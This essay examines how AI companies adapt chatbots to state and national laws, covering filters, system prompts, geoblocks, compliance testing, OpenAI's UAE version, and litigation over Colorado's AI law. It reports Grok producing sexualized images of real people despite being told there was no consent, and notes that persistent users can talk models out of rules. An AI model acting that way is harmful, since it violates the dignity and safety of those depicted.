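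| Separately fine-tuned version | High, and it recurs with each new model | Hard to predict | Side effects on unrelated answers |

With an access gate, the server looks up the user's state before the model receives anything and, if the service isn't available there, returns a notice saying so. The code does the same thing every time, so an engineer can check it by trying each state once. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examined twenty ways to govern a model while it is running, and found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon all offer some form of access control. The drawback of a gate is that the user in Reno can't talk to the app at all, and so misses any crisis line it might have suggested.

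A feature switch leaves the chatbot running but removes one function, perhaps a therapist character called "Dr. Anna". The switch is as dependable as an access gate. But such a character is often just a name, a picture and a paragraph of instructions, and a user who wants it back can ask the ordinary chatbot to play a therapist. Removing the character may be enough to comply with Nevada's ban on offering a chatbot therapist, because the ban depends on what the company programmed, but it wouldn't satisfy a law about what the chatbot says.

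The company can also add a sentence to the standing instructions, such as "The user is in Nevada. Do not describe yourself as a therapist, and suggest a crisis line if the user seems to be in danger." This takes minutes to write and adds very little to the cost of each request. It can also make the model do something helpful, which is difficult with a filter. However, an instruction makes compliance more likely without guaranteeing it. The user's messages go into the same prompt, so a persistent user may talk the model out of the rule. Naming Nevada in the instructions may also lead the model to mention Las Vegas when it isn't relevant.

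Filters check the user's message before the model receives it, the answer before the user sees it, or both. Ansari describes four different products. Amazon charges for a filter that customers can configure, and OpenAI gives developers a free classifier to run before or after the model. Google lets customers choose among five thresholds for each of four categories: hate speech, dangerous content, harassment and sexually explicit material. Anthropic enforces its own policy on its own servers, and the customer's software receives a code when the model refuses. A company could easily set a stricter threshold for sexual content in one state, but none of Google's four categories covers a chatbot that claims to be a therapist. The app's maker would need to train its own classifier on examples of such claims.

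A more flexible kind of filter reads a written policy each time it runs. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models that take a developer's policy and judge whether a text breaks it. A company could write one policy for Nevada and another for California, and a lawyer could edit either without anyone retraining a classifier. OpenAI acknowledged that these models are slower than conventional classifiers and may be less accurate than one trained on tens of thousands of labeled examples. When OpenAI tested them on several policies at once, the larger model got every policy right for fewer than half of the texts. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) took a related approach in *Controllable Safety Alignment*. They trained the model that writes the answers to follow a safety description in its instructions, so the same model can be strict for one customer and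 permissive for another.

An agent has to call a tool to buy, book or file anything, so ordinary code can also check that call against local rules before it goes through. This is more dependable than relying on the model to follow the rules.

The last method is to train the model further on examples of the desired local behavior. This costs far less than training a model from scratch, but the company must then store, run and test another set of weights, and repeat the work for each new model. It also can't assume that fine-tuning a model to obey Nevada law, for example, will make it more obedient. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models' Complicit Responses to Illicit Instructions across Socio-Legal Contexts*, fine-tuned models on widely used safety data to stop them from helping with crimes. With several of the datasets, training on example answers made the models less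 safe. Training on pairs of better and worse answers worked somewhat better, but the overall improvement was small.

Companies can combine these methods. If an instruction fails in 5 percent of risky conversations and a filter catches 90 percent of those failures, both fail in only 0.5 percent of risky conversations. In practice the gain is probably smaller, because wording odd enough to get past the instruction may also get past the filter.

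### What OpenAI allows to vary

OpenAI's statement *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (February 6, 2026) explains how far local versions of its models may differ. OpenAI said many governments want AI that reflects their own language, laws and culture but can't develop a leading model themselves. The company was already testing a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that uses the local curriculum and teaching methods.

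Some limits apply to every deployment, including those for governments. OpenAI says it won't let its models enable severe harms such as terrorism, persecution or mass surveillance, or let anyone use them to manipulate people or erode participation in civic life. In products it offers directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT, OpenAI also rules out any change to "the substance or balance of facts" in local versions, though these may speak differently from the global one.

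OpenAI also promises that if a law requires it to leave something out of ChatGPT's responses, each affected response will state what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the information itself. It promises to identify anything it adds as well.

These promises are in some tension, because leaving out facts changes the balance of an answer. If a country bans criticism of its army and a user asks about a war, an answer that omits the army's defeats is unbalanced, even with a notice that the law required an omission. Including the notice is still considerably better than leaving it out, because the reader then knows to look elsewhere.

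The promise also affects which method OpenAI can sensibly use. A filter that removes a passage can record the removal and trigger a notice. A model fine-tuned to avoid a subject may never produce the passage, so there would be no removal to record. OpenAI could train the model to add the notice as well, but it would then depend on the model to do so correctly every time.

### The version for the United Arab Emirates

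On the day OpenAI published its statement, Semafor's *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that the company was working with G42 on a version for the UAE. G42 is an AI conglomerate chaired by the UAE president's brother and national security adviser. OpenAI officials told Semafor that the version was for the country's government to use. It was expected to be fluent in the local Arabic dialect and might restrict some content. A person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's.

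OpenAI planned to keep offering the global ChatGPT in the UAE, changing it only where Emirati law prohibits content and giving notice when it does so. It would make the government version by further training an existing model, since retraining one from scratch would cost too much. Albergotti notes that models are somewhat unpredictable and that users can sometimes get around their restrictions.

A chatbot that favored the monarchy would be hard to reconcile with OpenAI's rule about the balance of facts. But OpenAI applies that rule to products it offers directly to consumers, and a version for civil servants might not count as a consumer product. The limits on manipulation and persecution would still apply. OpenAI also has a financial reason to be accommodating, because an investment fund backed by G42 bought shares in it in October 2025.

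Semafor reported that the details were still unsettled, and it is unclear whether the government version has since gone into use. If it is in use, anyone with access to both versions could ask each the same questions and compare the answers, which would be a fairly good test of whether only the language and tone had changed.

### Grok and the places "where it's illegal"

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X could ask Grok to alter photos of real people with requests as simple as "remove her clothes". The Paris nonprofit AI Forensics analyzed more than 20,000 images generated by Grok. More than half showed people in "minimal attire", and 2 percent of the people appeared to be minors, according to *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026).

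Indonesia blocked Grok on January 10, and Malaysia followed a day later. These were access gates too, but governments imposed them through internet providers, which can't see what a user asks a chatbot over an encrypted connection. The providers could therefore block the whole service, but they couldn't block only requests to undress people in photos. According to eWeek's *Grok AI Still Operational in Indonesia and Malaysia Despite Ban* (2026), the governments relied on blocking in the domain name system, the directory that turns a website's name into a numerical address. A user can get around such a block by switching to another directory or using a VPN. In a reply to a user on X, Grok's account called Malaysia's block "pretty lightweight". In Indonesia, the block reportedly covered only the Grok app and left the website open.

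X announced its own restrictions late on January 14. The Grok account on X, which replies to users' posts, would no longer edit images of real people to put them in revealing clothing anywhere in the world. X also said it would geoblock the generation of images of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal". In describing the geoblock, X named the Grok account and "Grok in X", the version built into the social network, but not the separate Grok app and website.

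The Associated Press tested the service the next morning and found that free users could still edit images with the "Edit image" button on X, and on Grok's own website and app, according to PBS's *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal* (2026). A free account based in California could still produce pictures of people in bikinis. The restrictions left several routes open, but the geoblock may still have worked as intended. X hadn't named the jurisdictions it meant, and it may not have thought such pictures were illegal in California.

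Reuters ran a larger test, described in LexisNexis' *Elon Musk's Grok still produces sexualised images at times*. Nine reporters in the United States and Britain uploaded clothed photos of themselves and one another, and asked the Grok chatbot to show the people pictured in sexualized or humiliating poses. They often told Grok that the person had not consented.

| Dates | Requests | Sexualized images | Rate |
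|---|---|---|---|
| January 14–16 | 55 | 45 | 82% |
| January 27–28 | 43 | 29 | 67% |

Reuters could not tell whether the lower rate reflected a change to Grok or chance. If the two sets of requests were equally demanding and nothing had changed, a gap this large would occur at least one time in ten. The public Grok account was by then producing fewer such images, so X's restrictions did have an effect where X applied them. When given the same or nearly identical requests, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama refused them all. Their refusals were not specific to one country, so those companies did not have to decide where the images were illegal.

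One of the reporters, in London, asked Grok for a picture of a male colleague in a bikini and explained that he was shy and would hate it. Grok produced the image, then made more extreme ones after the reporter added that the colleague had been abused as a child. A lawyer told Reuters that people in Britain who create sexualized images without consent can be prosecuted, so Britain was an obvious candidate for the geoblock.

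Laws on sexual deepfakes differ in which acts they punish. *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill* (Bailie, 2026), written for Northern Ireland's legislators, compares several of them. England and Wales punish intentionally creating an intimate image of someone without consent. South Korea also punishes possessing or watching sexual deepfakes. Australia's federal law covers sending them, and the state of Victoria also punishes making them. A geoblock would therefore have to distinguish between making an image and posting it, and sometimes between parts of one country.

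Consent is a further difficulty because the English offense depends on it and a filter can't detect it. A woman who edits her own holiday photo may produce the same image as a stranger who steals the photo and edits it. A company can block both, which is simple but stricter than the law, or ask users whether they have permission, though they may lie. Grok usually complied even when Reuters' reporters told it there was no consent.

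The governments' responses soon diverged. Malaysia and the Philippines, which had also blocked Grok, lifted their blocks after X's announcement. California's attorney general sent a cease-and-desist letter on January 16, and 35 state attorneys general wrote to ask how xAI would prevent such images. Britain's regulator Ofcom continued the investigation it had opened that month, and the European Commission began its own on January 26.

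The Commission had still not decided its case in early December 2026. The case falls under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess the risks their services create. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) found that none of X's three annual reports had assessed Grok as a risk. Grok comes in three variants, and Vergnolle argues that X should have covered each of them because each is either part of X or closely enough related to it. Which services count as part of the product also matters for a geoblock, because a company that treats its app, website and social network as separate services can easily restrict one and forget the others.

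### The EU's ban on nudification apps

The EU has meanwhile added a more specific rule. Since December 2, 2026, its AI Act has prohibited systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or sexually explicit or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The Commission's original draft of November 2025 did not include this ban. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the Council, which represents the member states' governments, added it in March 2026. This was about two months after the Grok scandal.

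A general image tool can fall under the AI Act's new ban even if nobody designed it for this purpose. Under the conditions quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), the provider is liable if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks adequate safeguards to "reliably prevent" them. A business that uses somebody else's system breaks the rule only if it uses the system to make such material. The maximum fine for a large company is €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

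These conditions suit the way chatbots work, because they concern the whole system, including its filters. The same weights could sit inside a lawful product and an unlawful one. The word "reproducible" also suggests a test much like the one Reuters ran. A chatbot that produces intimate images in 45 of 55 attempts would presumably meet that condition, while a single strange result that nobody could repeat might not. (Reuters did not ask for nudity, so its own images may fall outside the ban.)

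The ban applies only to what companies do in the EU, but it applies wherever they are based. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act covers foreign providers that place AI systems on the EU market. INHOPE's *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026), from a network of hotlines for reporting child abuse images, adds that the ban does not automatically cover European countries outside the EU. Nor does it stop a European company from selling a prohibited system abroad, which the digital rights network EDRi criticizes in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026). This law would therefore allow a provider to switch off the feature for users in the EU and keep it elsewhere. It is less clear what happens when someone in the EU reaches the feature with a VPN. Providers must allow for "reasonably foreseeable misuse", and a court might count VPN use as an example.

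Enforcement of the ban is only beginning. National authorities share the work with the Commission's AI Office, but 81 members of the European Parliament warned in late November that Belgium, Austria and Croatia lacked a proper framework for it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026). On the day the ban took effect, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep nudification apps from spreading through their app stores, search engine and social networks, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. The Commission's draft guidelines on the ban are open for comment until January 8, 2027.

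### Choosing where a model runs

Many providers let customers choose where their requests are processed. This choice controls where data is handled, though people sometimes mistake it for proof that AI can already follow local rules. A German hospital may want its patients' records to stay on servers in the EU because it worries about who could read or seize them. The servers in Frankfurt use the same weights as those in Virginia, and moving a request between them doesn't change what the model may say. A user in Reno is under Nevada law wherever the server is.

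Ansari's taxonomy includes both ideas under the name "jurisdiction-bounded inference" (inference means running a trained model) and gives it the highest of four readiness ratings, "currently deployable". Most of the evidence concerns where requests are processed. In the documents Ansari collected in May 2026, Anthropic offered a setting with two values, "us" and "global", so a company could keep requests inside the United States but couldn't choose a particular state. Google lets customers choose among regions, and OpenAI lets eligible customers set a region for a project. The one item about users' location is OpenAI's list of supported countries, which limits where its free service is available. This controls access and, like the processing settings, doesn't vary the model's answers.

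The rating therefore does little to support the claim that a chatbot can obey fifty sets of behavioral rules. Even for processing, it means only that a major provider sells such a product. Ansari warns that the records show which region accepted and routed a request but do not prove which physical machine ran the model. A regulator who doubted a company's word would need stronger evidence, perhaps from hardware that can cryptographically confirm what it is running. Ansari thinks that technology is two or three years from general use.

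How well the control works also depends on who tries to defeat it. Ansari considered twelve kinds of adversary, which differ in their resources and in their role, such as user or deployer. Jurisdiction-bounded inference was adequate against two, partly effective against two and inadequate against two, and the other six didn't apply. It becomes weaker if a decentralized network splits one request among computers in several countries. These are one researcher's judgments. A second person re-rated the readiness of seven of the twenty mechanisms and agreed exactly on five, so the ratings are reasonable but not precise.

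### How many tests would it take?

An engineer can test an access gate by trying it once from each state, but a rule about what the model says needs many tests because the model's answers vary.

Suppose a chatbot breaks a rule in a fraction *p* of relevant conversations. If the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 300 tests and a true failure rate of 1 percent, that chance is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. After 300 clean tests, the company can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 percent. (Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three: after *n* clean tests, the upper bound is roughly 3/*n*.)

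Fifty states with 20 rules each make 1,000 combinations, and at 300 tests per combination, every version of the model needs 300,000 tests. If each conversation and its grading cost two cents, an invented but plausible price, the computing would cost $6,000. Writing realistic conversations for all 1,000 combinations and having lawyers decide what counts as a correct answer in each would cost more.

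A bound of 1 percent is also rather weak. If a million relevant conversations take place each day, it allows up to 10,000 violations a day. Lowering the bound to 0.1 percent takes ten times as many tests, or 3 million in total. Even a good system will fail some tests. If the true failure rate were only 0.1 percent for every combination, about 260 of the 1,000 combinations would still show at least one failure in 300 tests. A regulator who treated every such failure as a breach would spend a lot of time investigating a chatbot that works well.

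Shared rules would greatly reduce the work. States often copy one another's bills, so each of the 20 rules might come in only a few versions. The company could then test each version thoroughly and check separately that the software selects the right one for each state. The selection is ordinary code, so each combination needs only one check.

| How far the states' rules agree | Versions to test | Tests of the model | Checks of the selection | Total |
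|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every state's rules differ | 1,000 | 300,000 | 1,000 | 301,000 |
| Each rule comes in four versions | 80 | 24,000 | 1,000 | 25,000 |
| All states share the same 20 rules | 20 | 6,000 | 0 | 6,000 |

Whether a company can reuse test results across states depends on which layer makes the change. If the software selects a filter and the model never receives the state's name, results for Nevada also apply to any other state with the same rule. If the prompt includes "The user is in Nevada", the model might respond differently when "Nevada" is replaced with "Utah", so the company would have to test both. Engineers can therefore reduce testing by keeping state names out of the prompt.

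Software can also write and grade many of the tests. Wang and colleagues built theirs from court judgments in China and the United States. A program turned the facts of each case into a first-person story and added a request for illegal help, which produced 5,747 prompts covering 269 types of offense. The same method should work in any country with suitable court records. Another model graded each response using specific questions, such as whether it contained assistance or advice, and people checked how reliable the grading was.

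Scores often differed between the two legal settings. Gemini 2.5 Pro avoided giving illicit help in 82 percent of the Chinese cases but only 67 percent of the American ones, while OpenAI's o3-mini did better on the American cases, with 71 percent against 60. Newer models have since replaced both. The Chinese and American prompts also came from different cases, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap. The results still suggest that a company shouldn't assume a model tested in one country will score the same in another. The prompt set is also too small to certify compliance for each type of offense. It has about 21 prompts per type, and even a perfect score on 21 would be consistent with a failure rate as high as about 13 percent.

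The study also shows why a test has to match the wording of the law. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, avoided giving illicit help in more than 80 percent of cases in both countries, among the best results. But it gave users a responsible warning or some guidance in only about 1 percent of cases. A test that counted only whether the model withheld help would have rated it highly, but the model would do very badly under a law that requires a chatbot to warn users or refer them to a crisis line.

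Automated graders make mistakes too. If a grader misses one violation in five, 300 apparently clean tests give an upper bound on the violation rate of about 1.25 percent instead of 1 percent. That is tolerable if someone has measured the grader's error rate. A more serious problem is that the bound applies only to conversations like those in the test. Users who deliberately try to break the rules will probably use wording the test's designers didn't think of, so the bound is little help in predicting how often they will succeed.

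A company also needs paired tests, which run the same conversation as if from Nevada and as if from Ohio, to check whether Nevada's restrictions are affecting people in Ohio too. Outsiders can run such tests with volunteers or VPNs, but to judge the results they need to know what the company has promised to do in each place. X never named the jurisdictions covered by its geoblock, so reporters could show that Grok still produced the images but not whether X had broken its promise.

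## State AI laws that regulate how a model is built

A provider can give a model separate instructions for users in Nevada because it adds them when somebody there sends a message. Developer duties apply much earlier, while the company is choosing training data or testing the model, which has no users to locate yet.

xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which began the company's lawsuit against Colorado, explains the effect of training with an example from basketball. Suppose a model's weight for the association between "Jokić" and "basketball" is 0.6, and its weight for "Gilgeous-Alexander" and "basketball" is 0.3. If a user asks who the best player is, the model names Nikola Jokić of the Denver Nuggets. A developer from Oklahoma City could then train the model on data that favor Shai Gilgeous-Alexander, who plays there, until his weight reaches 0.9 and the model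 names him instead. (xAI calls the example simplified, and real models do spread such a fact over a great many weights.)

After this training, fans in Denver also get Oklahoma City's answer because they use the same weights. The developer could satisfy both cities by training a second version of the model. It could also keep the same weights and add an instruction for users in one city, but that wouldn't satisfy a law that regulates the training.

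A state law on how a model is built affects the answers people get in other states only if it leads the company to change the model. If the law requires the company to leave certain data out of training, the model changes for everyone. If it requires a test, the model changes only if the company acts on the results. If it requires only a document, the company can send that to the state's regulator and leave the model as it was. The company can't confine any of these duties to one state's users, because there is only one model to train, test or describe.

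### California, New York and the European Union

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold that only very large models reach. Most of its duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone carry out a biological attack. The law counts an incident as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Developers must also publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new model, and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or sooner if lives are in immediate danger.

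SB 53 sets no minimum level of safety, so each developer chooses its own thresholds. But it requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, which could affect a model's weights. If a company promises not to release any model that gives serious help with biological weapons, and its tests show that a new model does, it must retrain the model, add safeguards or hold it back to comply with the law. This would affect users in every state, although California would be enforcing the company's own promise.

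New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to amend it. The amended law drops the ban and closely follows California's SB 53. From January 1, 2027, large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report incidents to New York within 72 hours. They face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

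Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models, including the ones behind ChatGPT and Grok. The European Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026. Providers must document their models, give information to businesses that build on them, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. Providers of the most powerful models must also test them, assess and mitigate "systemic risks", report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

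The copyright duty affects the weights most directly. EU law lets copyright holders opt out of commercial data mining, and under the AI Act's preamble, providers should respect this wherever they train their models. If a publisher in Lyon opts out, a company training a model in Texas should exclude that publisher's books. The model will then be less able to answer questions about those books, even for users in Ohio.

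| Duty | Law | Effect on the shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | SB 53, RAISE Act | Only if following it requires a change |
| Publish a report on each new model | SB 53, RAISE Act | None |
| Report serious incidents | SB 53, RAISE Act, EU | None |
| Document the model and summarize its training data | EU | None |
| Test the most powerful models | EU | None, unless the company acts on the results |
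| Mitigate systemic risks | EU | Often, though filters can do some of the work |
| Respect copyright opt-outs | EU | Direct, because the data are missing for everyone |

A publisher's opt-out in France may therefore change an Ohioan's chatbot more than anything SB 53 requires.

### Colorado's first law and xAI's lawsuit

Colorado went further than California or New York, though on a different subject. SB 24-205, which Governor Jared Polis signed on May 17, 2024, covered "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that play a substantial part in decisions about jobs, loans, housing, health care and similar matters. Developers had to use reasonable care to protect Colorado residents from "algorithmic discrimination", which included unlawful differences in how a system affected protected groups, even unintended ones. They also had to disclose the risks of such discrimination to their business customers,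 the public and the state's attorney general. Each violation could cost $20,000.

Polis signed the law "with reservations", and Attorney General Phil Weiser, the only official who could enforce it, called it "really problematic" in August 2025. The legislature couldn't agree on a revision, so it postponed the law's effective date from February 1 to June 30, 2026.

xAI sued on April 9, 2026. It made six constitutional claims, on free speech, vagueness, equal protection and interstate commerce. The company is registered in Nevada, has its headquarters in California and has no office in Colorado.

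One of xAI's two commerce claims is that SB 24-205 regulates conduct outside Colorado. The law protected any "individual who is a Colorado resident", wherever that person was. xAI gives the hypothetical example of a health care company with no presence in Colorado that uses Grok to make a medical decision about a visiting Coloradan. xAI could be liable in Colorado even though the developer, the company, the patient and the decision are all outside the state.

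The residence rule was probably the law's weakest point under the Commerce Clause. xAI cites a 2022 ruling in which the Eighth Circuit rejected a Minnesota law on precious-metal traders because it applied to dealings with Minnesota residents anywhere in the world. A year later, the Supreme Court's pork decision still left room to challenge laws that directly regulate out-of-state transactions by people "with no connection to the State". That phrase fits the clinic better than xAI, which states in its complaint that it has business customers and many registered users in Colorado. Colorado could have fixed this problem by changing a few words, so that the law protected people in Colorado instead of Colorado residents, but that would not have resolved the dispute over retraining.

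xAI's other commerce claim, under the Pike test, is that the law's burden on the national market clearly exceeds its benefit to Colorado. xAI argues that the benefit is speculative, because the legislature made no findings that AI systems discriminate, and that federal and state law already prohibit discrimination in the same areas. It describes the burden mainly as having to change Grok for everyone.

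### Could xAI have changed Grok only for Colorado?

xAI says it would have to "alter its products nationwide to accommodate Colorado's requirements". To support this, it explains that its chatbot and its business products all use the same general-purpose system, and that "every technique" for meeting the duty of care requires changing the training data, the model's internal architecture or the fine-tuning. If that were true, the nationwide effect would follow, because all of Grok's users share the results of training.

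But in its own list of techniques, xAI notes that some researchers propose rewriting the system prompt (the model's standing instructions), which changes none of those things. Elsewhere in the complaint, xAI describes output filters and names extra "response guardrails" as a possible way to comply. A company can add instructions or filters for one state only. X announced a geoblock on some of Grok's images three months before the lawsuit. In the complaint's Commerce Clause counts, xAI doesn't explain why it couldn't do something similar for Colorado.

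xAI could have made a better technical argument, which is that discrimination often shows up only across many decisions. Suppose Grok recommends interviews for 60 percent of male applicants and 50 percent of equally qualified women. Each rejection may look reasonable, so a filter that checks one answer at a time would miss the pattern. Further training could address it, and everyone would then get the retrained model. Even so, the Anthropic study that xAI cites on system prompts found that carefully worded prompts substantially reduced discrimination in simulated decisions. The study used Claude 2, a 2023 model, so the result may not hold for Grok, but it is evidence against the claim that every technique requires retraining.

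xAI also had a real difficulty in finding out whom the law protected. If an employer in Texas uses Grok to rank job applicants, geolocation can't identify an applicant in Denver, although the address on the résumé might. xAI would probably have to make the employer responsible by contract.

xAI could probably also have reduced its exposure by contractually forbidding business customers to use Grok for high-stakes automated decisions about Coloradans, because the law, as xAI quotes it, covered foreseeable risks from a system's "intended and contracted uses". xAI's consumer terms already prohibit using Grok for such decisions about people, but its business terms don't expressly do so. The restriction would have lost xAI some sales but wouldn't have required it to retrain anything. The word "foreseeable" is also hard to reconcile with xAI's complaint that it would be liable no matter how unforeseeable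 the discrimination was.

Colorado has not had to answer any of this in court, because both sides soon agreed to stop.

### The federal government joins, and Colorado replaces the law

On April 24, 2026, the US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. According to the Justice Department (2026), the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintended differences between groups, which the department regards as pressure to discriminate, and by exempting efforts to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". The law firm Jenner & Block pointed out that the government's complaint contains nothing about effects on other states (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026), in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*).

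Procedure may partly explain this choice. Chief Judge Daniel Domenico let the government join the case on the day it asked because the Civil Rights Act of 1964 gives it an unconditional right to join equal protection cases that the attorney general certifies as important. The act gives no such right in Commerce Clause cases.

The parties also asked the court that day to pause the case, and Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung agreed on April 27. His order, reproduced in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, lets xAI request a preliminary injunction, which would block the law during the case, up to 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules. Weiser may not investigate or punish any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on that request. The order also covers any replacement law that Colorado enacted in the same legislative session. Cooper and colleagues describe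 the agreement as protecting xAI, but the order's wording isn't limited to xAI, so other developers may be able to rely on it too.

Legislators introduced the replacement, SB 26-189, on May 1. The Senate passed it by 34 votes to 1 and the House by 57 to 6, and Polis signed it on May 14. The new law removes the duty of reasonable care, the mandatory risk-management programs and the impact assessments, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

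The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) requires developers, from January 1, 2027, to give business customers technical documentation about a system's intended uses, categories of training data, known limitations and proper use. Developers must also tell those customers about important updates and keep records for at least three years. Most duties toward individuals fall on the businesses that use the systems, which must notify people, explain decisions that go against them and offer a human review. Until 2030, the attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a violation, if it can be fixed, before suing.

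None of the new developer duties requires a change to a model. xAI could write one description of Grok and give it to customers in every state, or only to the customers the law covers. The new duties therefore provide little support for its argument about retraining. xAI might still object to the documentation as compelled speech, and the order allows it to amend its complaint.

Colorado also passed a chatbot law in 2026, HB 26-1263, which takes effect on the same day. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* lists the law's requirements, which include estimating users' ages, telling them they are talking to an AI and having a protocol for users at risk of suicide. These rules mostly govern how a chatbot behaves, so a provider could apply them to users in Colorado alone.

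No court has ruled on the merits of xAI's claims. As of November 16, 2026, the docket showed no motion for an injunction, and Colorado's rules were still in draft at a public hearing on October 26. Since xAI's deadline depends on the final rules, a ruling before the end of 2026 is very unlikely. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, objects to the January 1 start date and has asked for a delay of at least twelve months after publication (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). Weiser's office has promised only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", and Crenshaw points out that this promise is not binding.

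xAI has done no better so far against a California law, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. It sued in December 2025, and a federal court refused to block the law on March 4, 2026, according to PPC Land (2026). xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. The refusal was a preliminary ruling, and xAI's arguments there concerned trade secrets and free speech, so it says little about the Commerce Clause. It does show that a developer can fail to stop a disclosure duty even though the disclosure describes a model that serves the whole country.

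### The executive order and the AI Litigation Task Force

President Trump had singled out Colorado's law before xAI sued. On December 11, 2025, three days after Sacks warned of "50 different AI models", Trump signed the executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. The order describes state-by-state regulation as a "patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" and claims that Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination might force models to produce false results.

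The order told the Justice Department to create an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy, on grounds that could include interference with interstate commerce. It also told federal agencies to consider withholding some funds from states with "onerous" AI laws, and gave the Commerce Department until March 11, 2026 to publish a list of such laws. Cooper and colleagues noted that the department had published nothing by the end of April.

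An executive order can't cancel a state law. Congress has to pass a statute that overrides the law, or a court has to find that it violates the Constitution or conflicts with federal law. The task force can therefore only bring or join lawsuits, although the threat of a lawsuit or lost funding may make some legislators hesitate.

The intervention in Colorado was the administration's first move in court against state regulation of AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*. The department's announcement didn't mention the task force. The government also didn't use the order's theory that state laws burden interstate commerce, so the court won't test that theory unless it rules on xAI's own claims.

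In July 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported on a federal proposal that specifically mentioned Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, even though the state had repealed it two months earlier.

### The argument that one model needs one set of rules

Perault and Ramaswamy of Andreessen Horowitz propose that states punish harmful uses of AI within their borders and that Congress regulate how companies build models. They reason that a developer builds one model for the national market, so a state that regulates how it is built regulates the model people in every state use. They also worry about startups, which have fewer people to deal with many states' requirements.

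xAI makes a related argument by comparing AI with the internet, railroads and highways, which it says need a "cohesive national scheme of regulation". The phrase comes from the Tenth Circuit's 1999 ruling against New Mexico's law on sexual material. Colorado is in the same circuit, so the ruling carries more weight there than it would in California. But that court also upheld Kansas's licensing of online lenders in 2008, and the pork case has since weakened the reasoning that New Mexico's opponents relied on.

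Perault and Ramaswamy are right that a developer can't build a model separately for each state at a reasonable price. But the cost of complying with a state law on model development depends on what the law requires and on whether states accept the same work, so such a law isn't necessarily a heavy burden. Suppose, to use invented figures, that testing a new model costs $2 million and writing up the results for one state costs $50,000. The developer pays $4.5 million in total if all fifty states accept the same tests, but $102.5 million if each state requires its own.

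New York followed California's SB 53, which should make it cheaper for developers to comply with both states' laws. SB 53 also lets California accept compliance with a suitable federal incident-reporting standard in place of its own. The main duties in both states apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, so small startups don't have to pay to meet them. Colorado's laws are a greater concern for startups because they apply based on what a system does, and so can cover much smaller companies.

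xAI lists itself, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as the major developers and notes that all four have their headquarters in California. SB 53 therefore largely regulates companies based in the state, so an extraterritoriality claim against it is weaker than one against a similar law in a state where none of them is based.

### Does the reply about tailoring reach developer duties?

*Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, argues that the executive order relies on *Pataki*'s outdated picture of the internet. Companies can now use geolocation, identity checks, location-based access controls, and features that can be switched on and off. AI companies already adapt their products to different privacy and consumer laws, so differences between state laws don't by themselves force anyone to redesign a product for the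 whole country. The essay concludes that challengers need evidence that complying with a particular law is infeasible or excessively burdensome, and that only Congress can replace state laws with a national rule.

This argument is largely convincing for services, but the Supreme Court did not make the finding about tailoring that the essay attributes to *Paxton*.

The argument doesn't extend to a law that dictates training. None of the tools in the essay would let a developer do a separate training run for Colorado. A developer can use a feature switch to hide Grok's image editor from users in one state, but not to restore a book left out of the training data. The essay also says, without naming a particular AI law in support, that state AI laws don't "mandate uniform nationwide design choices as a condition of market access". That claim is true of SB 53 and of behavioral rules that a service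 can apply locally. It was at least disputed for SB 24-205, because xAI's complaint alleges that Colorado required such a choice.

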